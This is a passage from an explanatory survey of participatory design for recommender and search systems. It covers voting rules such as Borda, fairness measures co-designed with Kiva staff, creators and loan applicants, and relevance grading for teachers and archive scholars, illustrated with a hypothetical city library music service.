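These are good results for the software, but they come from a simulation that compared it with dispatchers' past decisions. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread more evenly than the dispatchers spread them without any participation. Shorter trips to poorer areas are harder to achieve, but a computer can check the distance to 380 organisations, which a busy dispatcher can't do. An engineer working alone with the same eight features might have written a formula that did just as well. Without such a formula for comparison,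 the test can't separate the benefits of participation from those of automation.

The simulation also assumed that any recipient that was open and took that type of food would accept a donation, and that somebody would drive it there. In practice, dispatchers had to deal with unanswered phones. In the earlier interviews, one volunteer was reluctant to take her son to certain parts of the city.

It is unclear whether the charity went on to use the system. The team had built the screen into the charity's existing software, and Lee and colleagues said their next step was a field deployment. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presents only the results on historical data and doesn't say whether dispatchers adopted the tool.

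### Why Borda tolerates errors in the models

A model that predicts 83% of someone's answers will often cast a vote the person would not have cast. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would still give the result that people's true rankings would have given. They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting ranking $\sigma$ when the true one is $\sigma^*$ is

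$$\Pr(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\, \sigma^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order, and $\varphi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the models are worse. The model therefore often swaps neighbouring options but seldom moves an option from the top to the bottom.

Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' true average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required gap depends on how accurate the models' predictions are. The guarantee does not hold for a large family of rules that follow the majority on each pair of options.

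An invented vote with 100 people shows why. Sixty people rank song x just above song y, and the other 40 rank y ten places above x. Suppose the models swap neighbours 30% of the time and never reverse songs that are ten places apart. The models then get 18 of the 60 people who prefer x wrong, so x loses 42 to 58 instead of winning 60 to 40. Adding more voters in the same proportions would not help, because every error moves a vote from x to y. Under Borda, y wins with or without the errors. Before any errors, y gains 400 points over x from its supporters, while x gains only 60 over y from the others.

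In the example, Borda gives the same winner with or without the errors, but 60 of the 100 people preferred the other song. This robustness therefore doesn't show that the winner is the right one. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that Borda is the most stable rule of its kind when random errors corrupt votes, and gives a partial result for three candidates.

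The guarantee assumes that one person's errors are independent of another's. If all the models lack a feature that matters, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, they will tend to err in the same direction, and combining them won't help. Unequal weights also reduce the protection. Three people's models get 46% of the votes, so the panel of 23 averages out random errors about as well as 12 people with equal votes would.

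Borda also ignores how strongly people feel. A listener with a mild preference and a musician whose income is at stake hand out the same points. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss. In its model, the best option offers at most

$$k\,\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

times the total benefit of Borda's winner, where $k$ measures how reliably people vote for whatever benefits them more. The limit is about 2.2 when $k$ is 1 and about 5.1 when $k$ is 5. It may seem odd that more reliable voters make the guarantee worse. But when people waver between two options, their votes reveal that the difference matters little to them, and perfectly reliable votes hide this.

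### When people want something that is not on the list

Methods that turn people's judgments into a ranking rule assume that the choices on offer are the right ones. Robertson and Salehi (2020) question that assumption in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's public schools as an example. Parents there could rank any of 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy their preferences as far as possible. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms, but segregation worsened, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

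A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to go elsewhere for a decent school. Parents could not express this by ranking the existing schools. A family without a car might rank a distant school low, and the district would see weak demand for the school rather than the need for a bus. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained segregated.

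Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, extended the argument with 27 interviews in San Francisco and Oakland. They found that stating a preference can take a lot of work. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for. Parents also had no formal way to influence the assignment beyond ranking schools for their own child, although many supported integration.

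The objection also applies to the library. A newcomer who has to choose between one reserved place and two can't say she would prefer a concert calendar or payment per play.

WeBuildAI avoids part of the problem because its participants knew the service from experience and judged what would be good for others, and the features came from open interviews. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power, and they cite Lee and colleagues' method as a way to let people influence a system's settings as well as its results. But starting with interviews moves some of the conflict to an earlier stage. Robertson and colleagues point to studies of organ transplants and of student volunteers at conferences, in which some participants thought a factor was very important and others thought nobody should use it.

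Procaccia suggests another reply, called generative social choice, in which a language model writes options that nobody had listed. In one step, the model receives a group's survey answers and a number $r$, and looks for the statement that makes the $r$-th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible. At the library, it might propose a compromise between strict popularity and reserved places. The method relies on a model's estimate of how satisfied each person would be, so real participants should check the result.

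An easier remedy is to add a "neither" button to every comparison, with space for a reason, and to send those reasons to someone who can change the options. If many musicians press it, the library should probably stop collecting comparisons and reconsider what it is building.

People also change their minds. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher on a resource-allocation project whose participants often ended with very different priorities from those they started with. Some first wanted resources near them and later came to think about poverty elsewhere. A model trained on their early answers would keep voting for priorities they no longer held. Lee and colleagues considered letting people update their models at any time. A ranking system should go further and give each model an expiry date, because the catalogue changes too.

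### From eight features to millions of items

Lee and colleagues used only as many features as people could understand, and they say that a system with hundreds would need new techniques. Their software took about five seconds per donation, and they considered it unsuitable for decisions that must take less than a second. For a feed, computing time is probably a much smaller obstacle than getting a person to give a sensible weight to each of a thousand inputs. Ranking 500 posts with 23 weighted sums each takes 11,500 short calculations, which is little work compared with running a large ranking model.

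One solution is to have the large model predict how well each song suits the listener, and use that prediction as one of about eight features that people can understand. Participants would then weigh it against other features, such as novelty and recent appearances. This could work at the re-ranking step, but in a catalogue of millions, candidate generation removes almost every song before then. Participants would need a separate say in candidate generation, for instance through a rule that every set of candidates must include some acts with few plays.

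Asking people to compare the items themselves would not scale. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the error in Borda scores estimated from such comparisons. If the comparisons cover all $m$ options evenly and $n$ people answer, one term of that bound is proportional to $m^2 \log m / n$, so going from 10 options to 100 would take more than a hundred times as many people for the same guarantee. Comparing features avoids this because people don't have to vote again when a new song is added.

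Large numbers of voters create a different difficulty, because there may be no time to consult each person's model. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) faced this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which involved 1.3 million voters and the choices a self-driving car should make in an emergency. They merged the individual models into a single summary, which Kahng and colleagues say may lose a good deal of accuracy. For a recommender, the simplest summary would be an average of everyone's weights, much like X's published formula except that the public would have supplied the numbers. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the voters want to favour newcomers and half want to hold them back, the weight ends up near zero and suits neither half.

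Recent work on modular AI offers a way to keep contributions separate without relying on a short list of features. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues contacted 236 researchers and obtained 61 language models that academic labs had already trained for their own purposes. They combined up to 32 of these using 14 existing methods. The best combinations beat single large models, most of them from around 2024, on tests of reasoning, knowledge and safety. In 2,250 blind comparisons, outside judges preferred the combined system's answer to that of a contributor's own model 70.8% of the time.

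Results depended heavily on how the models worked together. Methods that pick one model to answer each query often got worse as the pool grew, because the right model became harder to find. They were also easy to manipulate. One such method lost up to 73% of its accuracy when two of eight models were malicious, and a single contributor could take over by submitting many copies of one model. The methods that did best with 32 models trained the models further so that they adapted to one another.

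A musicians' association and a listeners' group could each contribute a model that uses lyrics or audio as input, so they would not be limited to the library's eight features. The library would have to limit votes by group, as the food charity did, so that nobody gained by submitting copies of a model. With separate models, a screen can show how each group ranked a song, but this becomes harder once the models have been trained on one another's answers. Nobody could read a group's priorities from a handful of weights, so its members would have to check their model on many example lists before letting it vote for them.

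Feng and colleagues did not test recommenders, and participants only agreed to the use of an existing model. The researchers ran the combined systems themselves and say they did not implement collective governance, though they mention WeBuildAI's Borda vote as one way to add it. Contributors have some leverage because they can withdraw their models, but this mostly helps groups that can afford to train one. A musician with 40 plays would still need someone to build a model with her.

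## Agreeing on measures of fairness and success

People who have agreed on a ranking rule still need to choose how to measure whether it does what they wanted. Engineers use such measures to train models, compare versions, and help managers decide whether to release them. Ekstrand and colleagues (2025) therefore treat evaluation as part of designing a recommender, and co-production includes an equal say in whether the results justify a release.

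Suppose the city library tests two versions of its music recommender for a month each.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Songs played from recommendations | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| Acts played at least once (of 400) | 64 | 230 |

The library would release version 1 if success means the number of plays, and version 2 if it means the number of acts heard. A statistician can test whether the differences between the versions are larger than chance would produce, but the people who stand to gain or lose should decide whether 1,000 plays matter more than an audience for 166 acts.

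According to *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022), researchers have published dozens of fairness measures but too few resources to help practitioners choose among them, especially in recommendation and ranking. The usual assumption has been that the platform should choose. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) argued that providers will generally not care whether a system is fair to others as long as it treats the providers themselves well, so the operator has to define any fairness measure.

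Interviews suggest that users' interest in fairness can change with discussion. Very few of the people interviewed for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) had ever thought about fairness to providers, but after a short discussion many said it mattered to them. A quick survey without that discussion would probably have recorded indifference.

### From a complaint to a number

In the library's workshop, a musician with 40 plays asked how she could reach 500 if nobody heard her. To check whether a new rule addresses her complaint, the library could measure newcomers' share of all exposure, the number of newcomers who gain at least five new listeners a month, or the time a newcomer takes to pass 500 plays.

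Each of these measures misses something. The share of exposure would look healthy even if a single newcomer received all of it. In the count of acts with new listeners, an act with five new listeners would count the same as one with 500. The time to 500 plays is closest to what she asked, but the library would have to wait months for it, and acts that gave up before then would never enter the average. She should see these options and what each one misses before anyone picks one.

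### Two ways to order four songs

For example, a list might have four songs, two by established acts (A) and two by newcomers (B). The logarithmic discount gives the four positions weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, which add up to 2.562. In the order A, A, B, B, the established acts get 1.631 of that total, or about 64%. In the order A, B, B, A, they get 1.431, or about 56%.

These percentages depend on how far down the list people look.

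| Assumption about attention | A's share in A, A, B, B | A's share in A, B, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic discount | 64% | 56% |
| Halves with each position | 80% | 60% |
| Only the top two positions count | 100% | 50% |
| All four positions count equally | 50% | 50% |

On a phone that shows two songs at a time, the third row may be the most accurate, and in that row the gap between the two orders is very large.

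Now suppose listeners prefer the A songs. The 2022 survey by Ekstrand and colleagues describes four ideas of fairness from research on distributing welfare, which lead to different orders. Under "fitness", resources go where they do the most good, which favours A, A, B, B because the preferred songs come first. "Reward" gives more to those who contribute more, so it also favours the established acts if they bring in most of the audience. "Compensation" makes allowance for people who face greater obstacles, such as newcomers who start without an audience, and would favour A, B, B, A or even a B song at the top. "Exogenous rights" are claims from outside the system. If the library's grant promised newcomers half the exposure, neither A, A, B, B nor A, B, B, A would meet that promise, but alternating A, B, B, A with B, A, A, B would.

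A common compromise is to give songs exposure in proportion to how much listeners like them. If listeners finish A songs 80% of the time and B songs 60% of the time, the A songs should get 57% of the exposure, and the order A, B, B, A is almost exactly right. If the figures are 90% and 50%, the A songs should get 64%, and A, A, B, B is right. The right order therefore depends on how much more listeners like the A songs. Choosing A, B, B, A over A, A, B, B would lower the list's total score (usefulness times discount) by about 2% in the first case and 4% in the second.

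A ranking that splits exposure fairly between groups can still be unfair within a group. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) distinguishes unfairness to a group from unfairness to a single provider, whose item gets more or less exposure than others of similar relevance. The two A songs get exposure of 1 and 0.631 in the order A, A, B, B, and 1 and 0.431 in A, B, B, A. The second order is more even between the groups but less even between the two established acts. To even out their exposure, the system would have to swap them from one list to the next.

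To judge this, someone without training needs more than the two percentages. She needs to know who belongs to each group and how many acts share its exposure. She also needs to know how often listeners finished each song and how many times the system had shown it, since a preference based on twelve plays might be an accident. It would also help to have attention measured on the actual app, totals for a month of lists, and the percentage change in exposure for each group. The 8-point move from 64% to 56% gives the newcomers 21% more exposure and the established acts 12% less.

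### What fairness means to Kiva's staff

Kiva, the nonprofit microlending site, is the best-documented case of an organisation working through such choices. People lend $25 or more towards loans for borrowers around the world, mostly through local lending partners. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) summarises the platform's aims as two quantities to increase, the total number of transactions and how equally funds are spread across borrowers.

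For *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries about how they applied fairness in their work. The employees' answers fell into four patterns.

| Idea of fairness | What it meant to staff | A ranking that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Do the most good, or lose lenders the least money | High-impact loans first, or low-risk loans first |
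| Equal opportunity | Fill the gaps that other funding leaves | Underfunded or high-risk loans first |
| Character | Let lenders judge who deserves a loan | Loans popular with lenders first |
| Duty | Make proper rules and follow them | Depends on the rules |

The ideas conflict in practice. Loans that do the most good often carry more risk, and lenders who lose money have less to lend next time. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, because a lender can lend the same $25 repeatedly if borrowers repay it. Some lenders also avoid beauty salons, and loans in Eastern Europe fill more slowly than loans in Africa. If Kiva pushes too hard against these preferences, lenders may leave, and there will be less money for all borrowers.

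The choice of comparison can change which gender a fairness measure favors. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, and about 80% of Kiva's loans have historically gone to women. But on Kiva, women's loans are much more likely than men's to get funded. Engineers would therefore promote men's loans if they measured fairness by funding rates on the site, and women's if they measured it by access to finance worldwide.

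Even "borrower funded" can mislead as a measure, because lending partners have often paid the borrower before the loan appears on the site. If nobody funds the loan there, the partner is left short and may lend less to the next borrower. A dashboard that counted each unfunded loan as a disappointed borrower would therefore often misidentify who was affected.

### Three kinds of justice and a dispute about "playing God"

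The next stage was to look for indicators Kiva could monitor. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, by Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, describes three workshops with nine employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour online sessions, one on search results for a new lender and the other on personalised emails to existing lenders. Participants listed everything that might affect fairness, picked the three most important factors, and discussed who would gain or lose if Kiva prioritised each one. They then described what success, a middling result and failure would look like.

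The researchers sorted the results using organisational justice, a theory from workplace research that covers how an organisation treats people and makes decisions, as well as who gets what.

| Kind of justice | Question | Dilemma for Kiva | Some proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Does the site treat and portray people with respect? | Moving stories attract loans but add bias | Emotion in borrowers' photos; depth and quality of information |
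| Procedural | Are decisions consistent and open, and do people keep some control? | Kiva's judgment or the lender's | Time left on a loan; share of users who search rather than rely on recommendations |
| Distributive | Who ends up with what? | Recorded outcomes or how fair they feel | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower; feedback on fairness |

Most fairness measures for recommenders cover only the last row, which is too narrow. For example, one participant guessed that lenders would pick a large, clear photograph of a smiling face. That would give an advantage to borrowers with a good camera, which a chart of funding by country would not show.

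The sharpest disagreement was over how far Kiva should steer lenders. An employee in the 2023 interviews had asked whether giving some borrowers extra help was equitable or "playing God". A workshop participant used the same phrase and wondered whether Kiva should tell lenders what is fair or give them good filters and let them decide. Others wanted Kiva to step in, for instance by promoting loans with little time left or rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. One proposal was to ask lenders on arrival whether they wanted to choose for themselves or have Kiva choose.

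Another employee had already given a good reply in the interviews. Some colleagues used to say that Kiva was a marketplace and not to blame for loans that went unfunded. The employee said this was untrue because Kiva wrote the algorithm that presents the loans. Even on a page with excellent filters, some loan has to appear first. This makes Kiva responsible for the order, but it doesn't settle which order Kiva should choose. The share of lenders who rely on recommendations can only show how much that choice matters.

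Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were the share of visitors who go on to lend, and funding rates for loans that were nearly full or about to expire. Nobody could predict how a change in one indicator would affect the others. Suppose 1,000 new visitors see popular loans first, and 100 lend $25 each, five of them to loans about to expire. If Kiva shows the expiring loans first, perhaps only 80 visitors lend, but 40 of them choose an expiring loan. Those loans then get $1,000 instead of $125, while the total falls from $2,500 to $2,000. The better order for borrowers over a year depends on how many lenders return and how many loans borrowers repay. One participant suggested starting with a set of weights, watching the results and adjusting. That is sensible, but it still requires someone to decide which results count as an improvement.

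No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers could not see lenders' details, for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers across the world raised problems of logistics, language and ethics. The researchers chose employees partly because employees will decide what Kiva does next. The staff cared about borrowers' dignity and knew the trade-offs well, but the absence of borrowers and lenders may have affected the choice of indicators. Staff argued that counting new lenders measures fairness to borrowers because more lenders means more loans. This is plausible, but any commercial site would also want more new customers. Borrowers might have asked first about the interest they pay or how their stories are presented.

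Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to build the indicators into a dashboard for Kiva's staff. Until staff use it, there will be no evidence on whether it changes the ranking or helps borrowers.

### Measures written by creators and dating app users

Providers can take part directly when they are easier to reach. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups, two with six people who post their work on social media and two with seven dating app users, who are providers because the app recommends their profiles. In 90 minutes, participants described unfair experiences, turned them into goals and a definition of fairness, and wrote at least one measure. The researchers asked them what data the measure would need, which groups to compare and what result would count as fair.

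One creator's path through the exercise shows how a concern can shrink.

| Step | What the creator described or wrote |
|---|---|
| Experience | The platform removed a video as "too sexual" although the creator was dancing fully clothed, and suppressed posts without explanation |
| Goals | Consistent exposure, and openness about policies, especially the reasons for removing posts |
| Definition | Equal opportunity for all users |
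| Measure | Average exposure for each demographic group within 5% of the others |

The last row no longer includes the request for reasons, so a platform could meet this target while still removing posts without explanation, as long as it did so evenly across groups. It is also unclear whether the 5% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If posts reach 10% of followers for one group and 6% for another, the gap is 4 percentage points, but the second group's reach is 40% lower. The platform would also have to know every creator's race and gender, which some would rather not disclose. A facilitator could catch many of these problems by reading the measure back alongside the original story and asking what is missing.

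Creators mostly complained of too little exposure. Several dating app users complained of exposure to the wrong people. They said the app kept showing men the profiles of women who had asked to meet only women, and that strangers sent racist messages. One of their measures counted how many completely incompatible profiles a user sees. By another, the app was fair if a profile reached at least 50–60% of its intended audience. A standard exposure score would count all those unwanted views as benefits, so a measure designed for music can do harm on a dating app.

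Some disagreements remained after the exercise. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, but another member of the same group made such art. Dating app users wanted more varied recommendations to counter discrimination, but also protection from people who might abuse them.

Participants also distrusted measures. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once a number looked good enough. Smith and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Another participant pointed out that an app could meet a fairness threshold for a small group by being so hostile that its members left. Tracking how many people leave, as well as how satisfied users are, would at least reveal those departures.

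The groups were small and made up mostly of white women, and nobody calculated the measures on real data. Some would be hard to calculate because several creators wanted exposure to depend on quality, which recommender researchers don't know how to measure well. Still, the study shows that providers can specify a measure, including a threshold, in an hour and a half and can see its weaknesses themselves.

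### Negotiating over ready-made measures

Another approach is to explain existing measures and let people bargain over them. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao et al., 2025) tested a four-step procedure: explain, ask, review and negotiate. Eighteen people with no background in AI each spent an hour with software that explained eight measures using a credit-rating model. They ranked their top three and said how much unfairness they would accept. The researchers then formed three teams of people with different preferences and asked each team to make a choice that all its members could accept.

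Four of the eight measures matter most for what followed:

- Demographic parity compares how often different groups get a good decision.
- Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same kind of job.
- Counterfactual fairness checks whether a decision would stay the same if only the person's age or gender, say, were different.
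- Consistency checks whether similar people get similar decisions.

Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although it is the fairness measure most widely used in research. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. The last two counts both include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first.

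| Team | How it negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes until it split three against three, then discussion | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness for people who complain |
| 2 | Everyone explained their choice and nobody moved, so they looked for a compromise | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | A debate dominated by two members | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity |

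All three teams ended up combining measures. This may be good judgment, since each measure captures something the others miss, but it is also the easiest way to end an argument. Team 1's version is the most useful because it specifies when each measure applies. With a plain list, the engineers would have to decide what to do when improving one measure makes another worse.

The participants were all in the position of loan applicants, and the outcome had no real consequences. Eight of the 18 found the software mentally demanding. Negotiations between a bank and its applicants, or between newcomers and established musicians, would be harder. A facilitator would need to stop two confident people from speaking for everyone.

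Most of the procedure carries over to ranking, but the measures have to be adapted. Conditional statistical parity could become a comparison of exposure between newcomers and established acts in the same genre with similar numbers of plays. One participant objected that credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing only people with the same history can hide the effect of age. The objection also applies to ranking, because past plays depend partly on past exposure. If the library compared only acts with equal plays, it would leave out most of what the musician with 40 plays complained about.

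### Letting people write their own criteria

Asking people to choose from a list of fairness measures limits them to what experts have already thought of. In workshops for *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), loan officers and other participants kept returning to whether applicants could afford the loan, which none of the ready-made measures covered. The resulting design let users add their own attribute.

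In *I think this is fair*, a follow-up to EARN, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide which features of applicants to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how large a gap to allow. The participants chose measures to suit each feature, whereas experts often apply one measure to age, gender and race alike. They also considered features well beyond those the law protects and mostly set stricter limits than experts do. Some wanted to design their own measures.

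Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let 18 people do so. They first said what fairness meant to them, then built criteria from menus and saw at once how the model scored. When the software couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot. One participant's criterion was

$$P(\text{predicted good} \mid \text{truly good},\ \text{foreign worker},\ \text{past late payment})$$

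This metric measures how often the model recognises good borrowers among foreign workers who have paid late before. A standard comparison of foreign workers with everyone else would obscure this very specific concern. Participants could also set rules for the process, for example that gender must carry no weight, or that being a foreign worker must matter less than credit history.

Each session took about 95 minutes, with a researcher present throughout. Participants saw the eight standard measures before writing their own, which may have influenced them, although the researchers told them the measures were only examples. For a recommender, the software would need different building blocks, such as positions, exposure and the number of times a song was a candidate. A musician could then ask how often the system shows folk acts with fewer than 500 plays to people who listen to folk.

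### One measure or several

A single agreed measure is useful because training ultimately needs one objective and a release decision must be yes or no. A published target such as "newcomers get at least 10% of exposure" is also easy for outsiders to check and hard for a manager to reinterpret, whereas a manager with fifteen indicators can usually point to one that improved.

But a single number suits cases where people want roughly the same thing. Burke, Voida and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* that a predefined fairness metric is a poor match for systems where several groups make competing claims. If a project averages those claims into one score, the groups that lose out can't see that they lost, or by how much. Separate indicators let them see both. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues hope Kiva's indicators will work as "boundary objects",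 which different groups can use in their own ways while still talking about the same thing. Staff who work with borrowers might look at the photo indicator and think of people without a decent camera, while staff who work with lenders think of which pictures attract loans. The two groups can still discuss what to do about photographs without agreeing on what is fair.

A single recommender can use several definitions of fairness. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) built one that settles the trade-offs between definitions with voting methods, and tested it on several datasets.

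The two approaches can work together if participants decide in advance which indicators have limits and which are for discussion. Suppose the library has tried its reserved fourth place for three months.

| Monthly indicator | Before | After | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who skip the fourth song | 30% | 34% | No more than 36% |
| Appearances per established act | 1,667 | 1,500 | At least 1,400 |
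| Newcomers with five or more new listeners | 12 | 140 | At least 100 |
| Appearances per metal newcomer | 0 | 6 | None |
| Musicians who say they know how songs qualify | 20% | 25% | None |

The rule passes because it stays within every limit, and nobody can change the limits now that the results are in. The last two rows can't block the release, but they show who has reason to object. Newcomers appear 29 times a month on average, but metal newcomers appear only 6 times, because the rule matches genres and few listeners play metal. This gap would not be visible in a single average for all newcomers. The metal musicians can now ask for their own limit at the next review. Most musicians also still don't know how a song qualifies.

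## Search systems: queries, collections and relevance

If the city library adds a search box to its music service, it will face decisions that came up less directly, or not at all, with its recommender.

| Decision | A question that musicians and listeners could help answer |
|---|---|
| What to collect | Do old recordings from local bars belong in the catalogue, or only songs that acts upload themselves? |
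| How to describe it | Who chooses a song's genre, and can a community reject a label that an outsider gave its music? |
| How to interpret a query | Does "blue" mean a title, a mood or a band? |
| What counts as relevant | Is a cover version a good result for someone who typed the name of the original? |

Recommenders and search systems both depend on a catalogue and its descriptions, but poor descriptions can matter more in search. A song whose description lacks the searcher's words may never appear in the results, however many people would have liked it. In *From Tool to Teacher*, Elsweiler (2026) adds that most systems are designed on the assumption that people know what they are looking for, can put it into words and will recognise credible information. People who don't fit those assumptions probably have the most to gain from taking part in the design.

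### Whoever judges relevance sets the standard

Researchers often compare search engines on a test collection, which has a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and grades people have given to documents for their relevance to each query. An engineer can reuse these grades to score any number of new systems without asking people for more.

A common score is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It multiplies the grade $g_k$ of the result in position $k$ by the same logarithmic discount that exposure measures use, adds up the products, and divides by the total for the best possible order:

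$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_k g_k / \log_2(1+k)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

Suppose the query is "solar system" and an engine returns three invented texts in the order X, Y, Z.

| Text | Grade for topic | Grade from a teacher who needs free, readable texts |
|---|---|---|
| X, a detailed journal article behind a paywall | 3 | 0 |
| Y, a free but difficult encyclopedia entry | 2 | 1 |
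| Z, a free news story about a Mars rover | 1 | 3 |

With the grades for topic, the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5, or 4.76. No other order gives a higher sum, so nDCG is 1.0. With the teacher's grades, the same list gets 0 + 0.631 + 1.5, or 2.13. The best order for her would be Z, Y, X, which gets 3.63, so nDCG is 2.13 / 3.63, or 0.59.

A rival engine that returns Z, Y, X would score 0.79 if graded on topic and 1.0 if graded by the teacher. Which engine scores higher therefore depends on who grades the results. Reporting a separate score for each group of judges would be better than averaging the two sets of grades, which would give X, Y, Z a score of 0.93 even though its first result is useless to the teacher.

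Nobody can grade every document in a large collection, so assessors usually grade a pool of the top results from several existing systems. The scoring commonly treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant. If all those systems favour encyclopedia entries, a new system that finds good news stories may get no credit for them. Teachers would need to contribute queries and documents as well as grades.

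Assessors are known to disagree, and some of their disagreement is systematic. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Gianluca Demartini described how people's political background affects what they judge to be misinformation. He also described how models behaved very differently depending on who had supplied the training labels. Demartini wants test collections to record who the assessors were. With that record, people doing participatory design could at least see whose standard a system had met.

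Language models can now grade documents too, and a working group at the same seminar asked when they can't replace human assessors. Grades for how well a document matches a topic are relatively easy to check against human grades. But a model that grades texts "as a teacher would" is a simulated participant and needs the same checks as other simulated participants.

### Teachers looking for texts

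Teachers search on behalf of their pupils, so they judge relevance in an unusual way. In *Enhancing Classroom Instruction with Online News*, Ekstrand, Wright and Pera (2020) studied how teachers look for authentic informational texts, which are nonfiction texts, such as news articles, written for a general audience rather than for lessons. The researchers first interviewed eight teachers for about half an hour each. The teachers were short of money and time. One had $200 a year for classroom materials, and another said that what teachers need won't be in Google's first ten links.

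The researchers then built LITERATE, a prototype that searched news articles and could filter them by length and reading level. Twenty-four teachers used it while thinking aloud. After a practice task on the solar system, they looked for two or three articles on a topic they were about to teach. This took 410 queries, about 17 per teacher. Experienced teachers needed as many queries as new teachers did.

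Much of the difficulty arose because many teachers typed terms from the curriculum, such as "solar system", instead of words a journalist would use, such as "NASA". The query "Solar System Lesson for 6th Grade" found nothing in LITERATE and mostly lesson plans and project ideas on Google. Teachers and engineers could work on this together, for instance by linking each curriculum topic to words that appear in the news.

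When choosing articles, 11 teachers mentioned connections to the real world, 7 mentioned curriculum standards and 6 mentioned what pupils already knew. Teachers also rejected articles that matched the query. One rejected a story about sperm-inspired robots, which an outside assessor might well have graded as relevant, because the class would just giggle.

The reading-level filter only partly met teachers' request. LITERATE estimated difficulty from the length of words and sentences, as a standard formula does, and ignored the content. Some teachers trusted the estimate too much. One who had filtered for sixth grade thought an article's introduction was too hard for sixth-graders, and another said that many pupils in that grade read at a first- or second-grade level. A test collection made with teachers should therefore record which class each relevance judgment was made for.

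This was consultation, since the researchers had designed the prototype and used it to observe teachers. They did not test whether the prototype worked better than an ordinary search engine. In their 2025 paper, Ekstrand and colleagues argue that teachers should be full collaborators, or even leaders, in designing the training objectives, metrics and experiments. A shared test collection would be a practical start, because the 2020 study had already called for realistic, repeatable teaching tasks.

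### What scholars want from an archive

Monasterium.net hosts over 685,000 medieval charters (legal documents such as grants of land). Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald (2026), in *What Do Humanities Scholars Need?*, report on five one-hour focus groups with 25 experts connected with the archive. There was one group each for archivists and curators; organisations that digitise or aggregate documents; the site's developers and managers; its users; and publishers and platforms that reuse its material. The analysis covers the 18 participants who were active researchers. They discussed recommendations, but most of what they said also applies to search.

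| Common assumption | What the researchers described |
|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | Needs change with the task, for instance between teaching and research, and an expert in one language may be a novice in another |
| Popularity or the system's authority earns trust | They want to know where a document comes from and to check for themselves why it appeared |
| People want more of the same | They also want documents that challenge their argument |
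| Each visit stands alone | A project can last for months, with long gaps between visits |

One participant suggested offering both "synonyms and antonyms", meaning results that confirm a line of research and results that contradict it. Ordinary nDCG can't measure this properly because it uses a fixed grade for each document. A charter that contradicts the first result may be valuable only to someone who has just read that result. To account for this, judges would have to grade whole lists, or grade each document after seeing the ones above it.

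In a companion paper on the same focus groups, *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) report that participants rejected popularity as a guide. "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" asked one. Another thought that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might make a good research topic. Participants disagreed on how adventurous the results should be. One researcher wanted only specific charters, while another wanted constant challenges.

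Participants were also worried about the collection. One feared that biases in the data would perpetuate the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues propose comparing the spread of recommendations across archives, periods and document types with that of the collection. This would show whether the system recommends poorly described charters too rarely, but it can't account for charters that nobody has digitised, so participants would also need a say in what to digitise next.

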